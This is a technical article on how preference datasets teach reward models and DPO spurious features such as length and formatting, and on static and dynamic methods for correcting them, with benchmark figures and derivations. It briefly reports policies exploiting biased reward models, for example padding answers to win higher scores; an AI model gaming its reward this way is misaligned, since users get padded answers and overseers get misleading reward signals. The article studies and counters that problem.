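# Static and dynamic methods for removing spurious correlations from preference data

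## How preference data teaches models the wrong features

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, the voters on a website, or another language model. Developers use this data to train chatbots because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a formula for a good one. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train one model to predict the judge's choices, then train the chatbot to write responses that this model scores highly.

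The labels also reflect things other than quality. Longer answers win more often, as do answers with bold type or lists, so a model can predict many labels from length and formatting alone. Developers can correct this with two broad kinds of methods. Static methods repair the dataset once, by a fixed rule, before training. Dynamic methods keep adjusting the data during training, based on what the model has learned so far.

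### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom. The chosen response explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, being both alive and dead until someone looks. The rejected response is identical except that it wrongly names "entanglement", a different phenomenon, instead of "superposition".

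A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually build one by copying a language model and replacing its last layers with a layer that outputs a single score, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe. The margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

$$m = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

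Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under this model the probability that the judge prefers the chosen response is the logistic function of the margin, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the log of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

A large positive margin gives a loss near zero, a margin of zero gives 0.69, and a negative margin gives a higher loss. Liu and colleagues ran an existing reward model on the cat example. It gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, a margin of 0.01, which is barely better than a coin flip. They then scored a third response that repeated the error and added seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It received 4.66, so the padding raised the score by 0.19, compared with 0.01 for correct physics.

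The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' scores, so anything that adds equally to both scores cancels out, leaving the differences between the responses. If the chosen response is both more accurate and longer, training can lower the loss by putting more weight on accuracy, length or both, and that pair alone is not enough to separate the two features.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, on the preference pairs themselves. The policy's own probabilities supply an implicit reward:

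$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may drift from that copy. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the margin. The margin enters the same Bradley–Terry loss, so an imbalance in the pairs can bias DPO much as it biases a reward model.

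### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of a response that makes it better or worse, such as factual accuracy. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not affect quality when the core features are held fixed. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built question-answering data in which 90 percent of the correct answers contain an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and none of the incorrect answers do. They trained Llama models on several datasets of this kind, with the spurious pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. Raising the share to 90 percent lowered accuracy on some tasks and left it level or slightly higher on others, so whether a spurious feature does harm depends on the task.

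An irrelevant date is easy to classify, and length is much harder. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, offer a definition that can handle it. Let R(x, y) be the true reward, meaning the actual quality of response y to prompt x, and let φ₁, …, φ_K be a list of measurable features. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\right] \text{ does not depend on } \phi_i$$

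A feature φᵢ is spurious if learning its value does not change the expected quality once the prompt and every other feature on the list are fixed. The expectation is over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, so a feature can be spurious on one dataset and relevant on another.

Whether length is spurious can depend on the prompt. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, length is spurious because "Canberra" is as good an answer as a paragraph of filler that ends in "Canberra". If a prompt asks for an 800-word essay on the causes of the First World War, length is a core feature because a 200-word response fails the request, however well written. The formal definition calls a feature spurious only if the independence holds for practically every prompt, so length would count as relevant across a whole dataset that contains both prompts. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that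 their definition may class length this way whenever it correlates with true reward.

Which features are on the list also matters. A longer set of repair instructions may be better because it leaves out fewer steps. If the list omits completeness, the improvement will be attributed to length instead of completeness. A rule that removes all of length's influence on the reward will therefore remove some real information along with the bias, and how much depends on the prompts.

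### How uneven the data is

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how often always picking the longer response would match the preference labels in three open datasets. Picking at random would match 50 percent. Picking the longer response matched 55.7 percent in WebGPT, where human annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 percent in a set of StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes. It matched 63.1 percent in RLCD, a synthetic dialogue set in which the worse responses came from prompting a model for unhelpful ones.

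In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting in four other datasets. Each cell below gives the figure for preferred responses, then the figure for unpreferred responses.

| Dataset (judge) | Mean words | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference (mixed) | 167 / 140 | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| LMSYS-Arena (human) | 192 / 160 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
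| AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | 325 / 239 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 198 / 175 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 |

Preferred responses are longer in every dataset and more often contain bold type and lists. The widest gap is in AlpacaEval, where bold type appears about two and a half times as often in preferred responses. GPT-4 also judged UltraFeedback, but the gap in bold type there is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the UltraFeedback instructions had GPT-4 grade truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, and the label came from the average.

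These raw counts do not control for quality. A stronger chatbot may write better answers and also use more bold type, so part of the gap may reflect quality. The table shows which shortcuts a model could learn, but determining which ones it did learn requires pairs that differ only in format.

### From a mild imbalance to a strong preference

Zhang and colleagues built such pairs. For each format, they took 200 responses that contained it, removed it, and had each tested model compare the two versions. A model unaffected by the format would prefer the formatted version 50 percent of the time, with ties counting as half. One of the models, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, was trained on the RLHFlow data in the first row of the table. It preferred the version with bold type in 95.5 percent of pairs, the version with lists in 68.5 percent, and the version with emoji in only 15 percent.

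In the RLHFlow training data, preferred responses make up about 58 percent of the responses with bold type, 58 percent of those with lists and 45 percent of those with emoji, as calculated from the table. The reward model exaggerated all three imbalances. It exaggerated bold type far more than lists, although the two were equally lopsided in the data, so feature counts in a dataset are a poor guide to the strength of the resulting bias.

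The length results of Singhal and colleagues fit this. They trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, sampled eight responses per prompt and correlated score with length. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on StackExchange and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance and ended up with the strongest correlation. (A policy trained against such a reward model lengthens its answers in turn. On WebGPT the average went from 100 to 230 tokens.)

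Existing datasets differ in many ways at once, so comparing them leaves the cause uncertain. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a training set based on UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had the format. Without the added pairs, the reward model favoured lists in 51 percent of test pairs. This rose to 71.5 percent when list pairs made up 0.14 percent of the training data, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. The rate for bold type started at 57.5 percent, barely changed with the smaller addition and reached 88 percent with the larger one.

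The 50 percent target is open to dispute because readers may really prefer a list. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgments as the target instead. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrite the results to undo the change, so that both answers in a pair carried the same traces of machine rewriting. Rewrites like these, which change a surface feature and are meant to keep the content, are called counterfactual responses. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

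Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on counterfactual pairs, and the models picked the structured answer 89.5 percent of the time. In a sample of the models' training data, annotators had picked the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was structured. This gap is weak evidence of amplification, because people also liked the structured versions in the counterfactual pairs, and the models differed from the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. The evidence that the models learned the wrong preference is much stronger for jargon and vagueness, where they differed from the majority more than half the time. Averaged over all five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with reward model preference.

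### How researchers measure the problem

Tests on matched pairs isolate one format at a time, while benchmarks check whether a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. RewardBench (Lambert et al.), the first widely used benchmark, consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response. It covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and includes test sets from older preference datasets at half weight. A reward model is correct on an item if it scores the chosen response higher, so random scoring gets half of them right. RewardBench is less suited to studying style because some subsets pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. In one subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model can do well by recognising the stronger model's polish.

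Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to prevent this. In most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected response, and the rejected one contains an error. GPT-4o also produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists). Pairing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

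| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

RM-Bench has three splits. Length and formatting favour the right answer on Easy, favour neither answer on Normal, and favour the wrong answer on Hard. A model that scored by style alone would get 100 percent on Easy, 50 on Normal and 0 on Hard, while a model that ignored style would get about the same on all three. In the 2024 results, the reward model with the best overall average scored 89.0 percent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, where it was below chance. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on a popular open dataset without any repair and got similar scores of 87.6, 70.6 and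 42.4 percent.

A model can score well on Hard by penalizing long, formatted answers, so a high Hard score alone does not prove that the model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct is probably an example, with scores of 57.5 percent on Easy and 69.4 percent on Hard in the 2024 results.

This reversed bias has since appeared in leading reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five of them on school arithmetic problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded, but none of the five did. An older model ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was padded, while several newer ones did so less often. The paper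 links the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. That is plausible, though the models also differ in size and in the underlying language model.

Many researchers now also use RewardBench 2 to check whether a repair has damaged a reward model's general ability. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the chance score to 25 percent. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For full marks, every correct answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong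 answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. A reward model that arbitrarily scores "red" far above "green" therefore loses points even if it never ranks a wrong answer first.

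## What makes a method static or dynamic

Most repairs of preference data change which pairs a model trains on, how much each pair counts, or both. One formula covers them all:

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{i \in D_t} w_i \left[-\log \sigma\big(m_i(\theta)\big)\right]$$

θ is the set of parameters of the model in training, D_t is the set of pairs in use at training step t, and m_i(θ) is the margin that the model gives pair i. The expression in brackets is the Bradley–Terry loss, and w_i is the weight of the pair. Ordinary training uses the same pairs throughout and gives each one a weight of 1.

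A method is static if the weight depends on the text of the pair alone. It is a one-time model-based method if the weight depends on a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model that stays frozen while a new model trains. It is dynamic if the weight depends on θ_t, the parameters at the current step. In that order:

$$w_i = f(\text{pair}_i) \qquad w_i = f(\text{pair}_i;\ \theta_{\text{checkpoint}}) \qquad w_i(t) = f(\text{pair}_i;\ \theta_t)$$

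Suppose a chosen response has 300 words, 200 of them padding, and the rejected response has 100. A static rule might halve the weight of any pair whose chosen response is more than twice as long as the rejected one, so this pair has a weight of 0.5 throughout training. A model-based method might remove the padding, score the pair again, and set the weight to the fraction of the original margin that remains. If a finished reward model gives a margin of 2.0 with the padding and 0.4 without it, the weight is 0.2, and a method that calculates weights only once keeps it there. A dynamic method repeats the calculation with the model being trained. Early in training, the two margins might be 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.8, and the weight would fall only if the model came to rely on padding.

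A static method can still use a language model, for instance to rewrite a response without bold type. It stays static as long as no model's scores determine which pairs to change or how much to change them.

The unweighted loss also responds to the current model. The gradient for one pair is

$$-w_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla_\theta m_i$$

The factor σ(−m_i) is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4, so a pair that the model already ranks confidently has little further effect. But the factor is the same whether the margin comes from accuracy or from length, so the weight has to account for the difference.

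### Dependence, timing and replacement

The word "static" often covers two different things. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) applies it both to rules about surface features, which involve no model, and to model scores from before training. These share only the property that they don't change during training. How often a method recomputes a weight is a separate question from what the weight depends on.

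A static method can change its weights during training. For example, a schedule that halves the weight of long pairs after the first 1,000 steps is static, because a developer can write it in advance without looking at the model. A method that recomputes its scores dozens of times is still one-time if it finishes before the final model starts training. Some dynamic methods update the weights at every step. Others update them a few times per run, so the weights lag behind the model between updates.

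Third, methods differ in whether they change the pairs themselves. Weights can only rescale comparisons already in the dataset, so if a policy starts filling its answers with tables and no pair contains one, reweighting can't supply the missing comparison. In iterated collection, developers sample new responses from the current policy and have a judge compare them, which changes D_t itself even when every weight is 1.

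### Delete, relabel, reweight, add

Deleting a pair sets its weight to 0, reweighting sets it to some other value, and including five copies acts like a weight of 5. None of these changes the direction of the training signal, so a pair with a weight of 0.1 still pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, but more weakly.

Relabelling can change the direction. Swapping the two labels turns the loss into −log σ(−m). A softer version assigns a probability p that the chosen response really is better:

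$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. The best margin m is about 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 0 for p = 0.5, which marks a tie.

Adding puts new pairs into D_t, such as a pair where the shorter response wins. Replacing a response in an existing pair is equivalent to deleting that pair and adding another.

Whether a method reweights, deletes, relabels or adds pairs matters most when a spurious feature accompanies the chosen response in nearly every pair. If the chosen response is longer in every pair, length still predicts the label perfectly after deleting some pairs or applying any positive weights. Only relabelling some pairs or adding others can change that.

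### Cases near the boundary

DynaCF writes counterfactual versions of the chosen responses before training. At every step, it scores them with the current reward model and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shift most. The method is dynamic because the weights depend on the current model, although the texts stay fixed. It only reweights existing pairs, since the counterfactuals never enter the loss as pairs. Any scheme like this has to treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by becoming more sensitive to surface changes, since that would shrink the weight.

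Other methods compute scores with one model and use them to train another. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selects training pairs using the scores of proxy reward models, which makes it a one-time model-based method. A proxy's bias can carry over into the selection, so the paper also corrects the proxies with a length penalty and with sampling that balances pairs whose chosen response is longer against those where it is shorter. Even if the proxy is unbiased, the new model may learn a shortcut that the proxy didn't.

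*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) filters each batch by DPO's implicit margin under the current policy, targeting pairs whose margins are far from the average. A very high margin suggests that the policy has little left to learn from the pair, and a strongly negative one suggests a labelling error. This is dynamic deletion, and it counts as a repair of the data. The method also raises β for batches with a high average margin and lowers it for batches with a low one. That changes the loss function for each pair, so it falls outside the definition. This distinction is partly a convention, because any loss that falls as the margin rises has the same gradient as the Bradley–Terry loss with suitable weights. The filter also doesn't target spurious features, so a pair that the policy ranks correctly because of length will pass if its margin is typical.

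A penalty in the loss is a clearer case. A developer can add a term that grows with the correlation between score and length:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_\theta, \text{length})\big|$$

A penalty term adapts to the model at every training step but leaves the pairs, labels and weights unchanged. When every chosen response is the longer one, a penalty can train the model against long responses, but no choice of positive weights can. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) leaves the data unchanged and adds a causal regularization term to reward-model training, with a coefficient that developers tune. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also leaves the data unchanged. It uses a small extra model to fit the relation between length and reward, and the fitted curve changes during training.

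*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also presents its method as a change to the loss, but it could equally count as a change to the data. The method is meant to remove the influence of confounders, which are factors that affect both the prompts and the labels. In the HH-RLHF dataset, for example, the confounder is whether annotators worked in a helpfulness mode or a harmlessness mode. The method inserts each mode into the prompt in turn and averages the DPO loss over the two. Ordinary DPO would have the same loss on a dataset with two half-weight copies of every pair, one with each mode in the prompt, so the method can be read as a static addition.

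Edits at inference change neither the data nor the training. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. They compared 500 responses in Markdown with plain-text versions of the same content, picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, and set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Accuracy on the RM-Bench Hard split rose by 7.3 points on average across six reward models. The training data was unchanged, so a new model trained on it could learn the same bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects the scores of a finished reward model, so it also falls outside the definition.

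An inference edit can still produce a data repair if the edited model then labels pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found neurons whose activity tracked length, bold type and three other features, and fixed those neurons at their median values. The edited reward model scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. The resulting dataset is a one-time model-based repair. Training policies on it instead of on labels from the unedited reward models raised their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.4 to 4.4 points across four combinations of reward model and policy.

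### What came from work on classifiers

Researchers had tried most of these options on classifiers before 2022. Adversarial filtering deletes examples that are too easy to predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a version called AFLite, which *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analysed. Before the final model trains, AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random portions of the data and deletes the examples whose labels they predict most reliably. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier briefly, then trained a second one with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Both methods are one-time and model-based. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) instead trained two networks side by side. A modified loss made one network favour easy examples. The other gave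 more weight to examples on which this biased network had the higher loss of the two, and these weights were recalculated for every batch. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) for neural networks. It starts from groups that people define in advance, such as waterbirds photographed on land. At every step it shifts weight towards the groups with the highest current loss, so the groups are fixed but the weights are dynamic.

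Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on the same groups with fixed group weights, sampling every group equally often. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group, in percent.

| Dataset (spurious feature) | No repair | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA hair colour (gender) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs (negation words) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

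Fixed weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets and none on MultiNLI, where the model fitted the rare group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped). For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, they give a counterexample with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

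*Just Train Twice* contains evidence in the other direction. On Waterbirds, its fixed list of errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 percent. Updating the list every 10 epochs (passes through the data) lowered this to 77.1 percent, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6 percent, so the harm came from frequent updates, at least on this dataset. The results may differ from those for group DRO because group DRO updates a handful of group weights, whereas a list of individual errors can change erratically from one update to the next. In DynaCF's experiments on reward models, more frequent updates helped.

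Preference learning adopted the idea of weighting training examples by the model's behaviour on them, but methods can respond to similar behaviour in opposite ways. *Just Train Twice* gives misclassified examples more weight because they often break the spurious pattern, while β-DPO tries to filter out pairs with strongly negative margins because their labels may be wrong. A pair in which a short, accurate answer beats a long one and a pair with swapped labels can both have a high loss, so a method that uses only the loss cannot distinguish them. Rescoring a counterfactual response provides separate evidence by testing whether the margin depends on surface features.

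## Deleting or balancing pairs by a fixed rule

The simplest static method is filtering. A developer writes a test for a pattern, such as a search for the asterisks that mark bold type, and deletes every pair in which either response contains it. Balancing keeps more of the data, because the developer deletes only enough pairs to make the pattern equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Both methods produce an ordinary dataset that anyone can inspect.

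### Deleting every pair with the pattern

Zhang and colleagues took pairs of UltraFeedback responses whose GPT-4 grades differed by more than 1.0 and trained one reward model on all of them. They trained a second after deleting every pair in which either response contained bold type or a list, which removed 57 percent of the data. They trained a third on all the pairs, with a loss penalty on the correlation between score and format.

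The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical response (50 percent is neutral) and its accuracy in the four RewardBench categories. Zhang and colleagues first removed the RewardBench items in which only one response had the format, so the bias could have little effect on accuracy.

| Training | Prefers bold (%) | Prefers lists (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
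|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| All pairs, penalty in the loss | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Deletion removed the measured bias but lowered accuracy by between 3.7 and 7.6 points in every category. The penalty removed about as much bias with almost no loss of accuracy, so a reward model doesn't need to favour bold type and lists to do well on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss from deletion to the smaller dataset. They are probably right, but they did not train a model on a random 43 percent of the pairs for comparison, so the kind of pair they deleted may also have contributed. Answers with lists tend to come from prompts that ask for steps, options or comparisons, and deletion removes many of those prompts from training.

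The number of pairs deleted depends on how common the pattern is. In the UltraFeedback counts given earlier, bold type appears in about 3 percent of responses and lists in about 31 percent, so lists must account for most of the deleted pairs. A filter for bold type alone would delete few pairs. A filter for lists could delete fewer pairs if it removed only those in which one response contains a list and the other doesn't. Pairs in which both responses contain a list could stay, because a feature that both share largely cancels out of the margin. Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

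Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, also report a deletion baseline, with format preferences of 49.0 and 52.5 percent and the same four accuracies as in the table. They describe a newer Llama model and a training set that includes some deliberately biased pairs, yet all their figures, including those for the unrepaired model, match those of Zhang and colleagues to the decimal. Separate training runs would almost never agree that closely, so the two papers are best counted as one deletion experiment.

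Deletion also leaves the model untrained on the kind of pair removed. The starting model in Zhang and colleagues' injection experiment had trained on no such pairs and still preferred bold type 57.5 percent of the time. They call this a significant bias, but the figure is weak evidence by itself, because the margin of error with 200 test pairs is about 7 points either way and a very similar recipe gave 49.0 percent in the table above.

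Their next step gives it some support. They used this reward model to label responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the same Llama model on the labels with DPO. Llama already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more of both after training. A reward model is built on a language model that has seen plenty of formatted text, and deletion removes every pair that could correct any preference for formatting it learned there. The increase could also have occurred because the better answers in that sample happened to be the formatted ones.

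### Balancing length

Filtering out pairs whose responses differ in length would delete almost all of them, so Singhal and colleagues balanced length instead. Their procedure groups pairs by how much longer or shorter the chosen response is, in steps of 10 tokens, and makes the distribution symmetric around zero. For example, if the chosen response is 20 to 29 tokens longer in 900 pairs and 20 to 29 tokens shorter in 600, the developer drops 300 of the 900 at random, then balances each remaining step the same way.

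If the longer response is preferred in a fraction p of the pairs, balancing by deletion has to remove at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the dataset. With the shares that Singhal and colleagues counted, that is about 11 percent of WebGPT, 19 percent of the StackExchange set and 26 percent of RLCD, far less than the 57 percent that the format filter removed.

After balancing, the longer response is preferred in half the pairs, so length alone does not predict the label. But a reward model combines length with everything else it can detect in a response, and a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself can help predict it when combined with others.

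### The two channels

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what a model learns in a case simple enough to solve by hand. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, some core and some spurious. Let Δ be the feature differences in one pair, chosen minus rejected, and let the margin be a weighted sum of them, m = w·Δ. Training settles where the average of σ(−m)Δ over the data is zero. For small margins σ(−m) is close to 1/2 − m/4, which turns the condition into μ/2 − Σw/4 = 0, or

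$$w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Here μ is the average of Δ. Σ is the second-moment matrix, which holds the average products of the differences. Its diagonal entries give the average squared difference in each feature, and its off-diagonal entries show how far differences in one feature go along with differences in another. (DPO divides the result by its constant β, which the example below sets to 1.)

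With one core feature c, such as accuracy, and one spurious feature s, such as length, the formula gives this spurious weight:

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Spurious features gain weight through two channels. The mean channel is μ_s, which is positive when chosen responses are longer on average. The correlation channel is Σ_cs, which is positive when larger advantages in accuracy tend to come with larger advantages in length. Moya and colleagues call the effect of this second channel leakage, because weight that belongs to the core feature shifts to the spurious one. They prove that if either quantity is non-zero, the spurious weight is also non-zero, except in special cases where the two terms cancel.

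In one example, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.3 off it, and chosen responses lead by 0.5 in accuracy and 0.2 in length, so μ = (0.5, 0.2). The weight on length, the spurious feature, is 2 × (0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.91 ≈ 0.11. If a developer then balances length perfectly without changing Σ, μ_s becomes zero.

| Mean length difference μ_s | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (original data) | 0.97 | 0.11 |
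| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.00 (balanced) | 1.10 | −0.33 |

Balancing preference pairs by length has turned a mild preference for long responses into a preference for short ones three times as strong. When the chosen response is much more accurate, it also tends to be longer. The model soon gives such pairs a large margin, and the weight updates then come from pairs whose responses are close in accuracy. Because balancing makes the average length difference zero across all pairs, the chosen response in these close pairs tends to be the shorter one, so the model learns to prefer shorter responses.

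The developer should have aimed for the row with 0.15. If judges looked only at accuracy, and accuracy and length were correlated as they are in this Σ, the chosen responses would still be longer by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average. Only the remaining 0.05 of the gap reflects a preference for length, so removing the full 0.20 overcorrects. A raw count of how often the longer response wins can't separate that preference from the effect of judging accuracy.

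At the example's typical margin of about 1, the linear approximation gives 0.25, while the true value of σ(−1) is 0.27, so the exact weights would differ somewhat. In practice, removing pairs to balance the data also changes Σ, so a developer could end up with more or less leakage.

### Why more data does not help

μ and Σ are averages over the source of the data. A larger sample from the same annotators, prompts and chatbots estimates these averages more precisely, so the learned weights move closer to 2Σ⁻¹μ. If that formula gives length a weight of 0.11, a hundred times more data gives a more exact 0.11.

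Moya and colleagues express this by splitting the deployed model's shortfall, relative to the best weights for the deployment data, into an estimation part and a shift part. The estimation part comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. The shift part comes from the difference between training and deployment data and does not depend on sample size. It grows with the spurious weight and with the change in the average spurious difference, so a model that relies on length does no harm as long as length is related to quality in the same way as in training.

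They tested this in a small neural network trained on artificial features. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, accuracy stayed near 25 percent, well below chance, however many training pairs they added. They also trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while features such as lobby size and number of employees only correlated with it in training. The model chose correctly in 92 percent of cases when the correlation held, 74 percent when it was absent and 64 percent when it was reversed. All of these tests use data with cleanly separated core and spurious features, unlike real preference data. They propose adding ties to the data, which the next section covers.

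The average length difference between chosen and rejected responses can be a poor guide to a reward model's length bias. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on Skywork-Preference-80K, a dataset in use today, in which the chosen texts average 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the prompt. But the model's scores on RM-Bench rose with length, with a correlation of 0.53. Leakage could explain this, as could a preference for length that the underlying language model already had. A few very long rejected responses could also raise the rejected average even if the longer response is chosen in most other pairs. Li and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

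A stricter rule would balance length within each level of the quality gap. The chosen response would be longer as often as it is shorter, and by as much on average, both among pairs where it is slightly better and among pairs where it is much better. This sets both μ_s and Σ_cs to zero, so the formula gives length no weight. But the rule requires a quality grade for each response, unaffected by its length, and a developer with such grades would have little need to balance the pairs.

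Work on classifiers has reached similar conclusions. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) analyses balancing with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The paper proves that balancing a feature against the label does not delete the arrow between them, and that the balanced data may not fit the intended graph. A penalty in the loss that assumes the arrow is gone can then work badly on balanced data, so combining balancing with a penalty is not necessarily safer than using one of them alone.

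### Can balancing ever be complete?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation and still leave a useful dataset. They wrote about text classifiers, and their example is a sentiment dataset with four entries: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "not good" and "very bad" are negative. The dataset is balanced because each word appears once with each label. A model can still get every entry right by memorising the two-word phrases, but it will then misjudge "not very good".

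The same thing can happen with preference pairs. Suppose four responses are equally accurate, and judges like lists in long responses but not in short ones. The long response with a list and the short plain response each beat the long plain response and the short response with a list. Over these four pairs, the longer response wins once and loses once, and so does the response with a list. Both features are balanced, but together they predict every label.

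A developer can also balance the combination by adding the same four pairs with their labels swapped. A model then can't learn any format preference from these pairs, even one that many readers would defend. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the general point that balancing single features leaves correlations in their combinations, but balancing every combination, up to the length of the longest text, removes all signal. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones, and whether an algorithm could find it.

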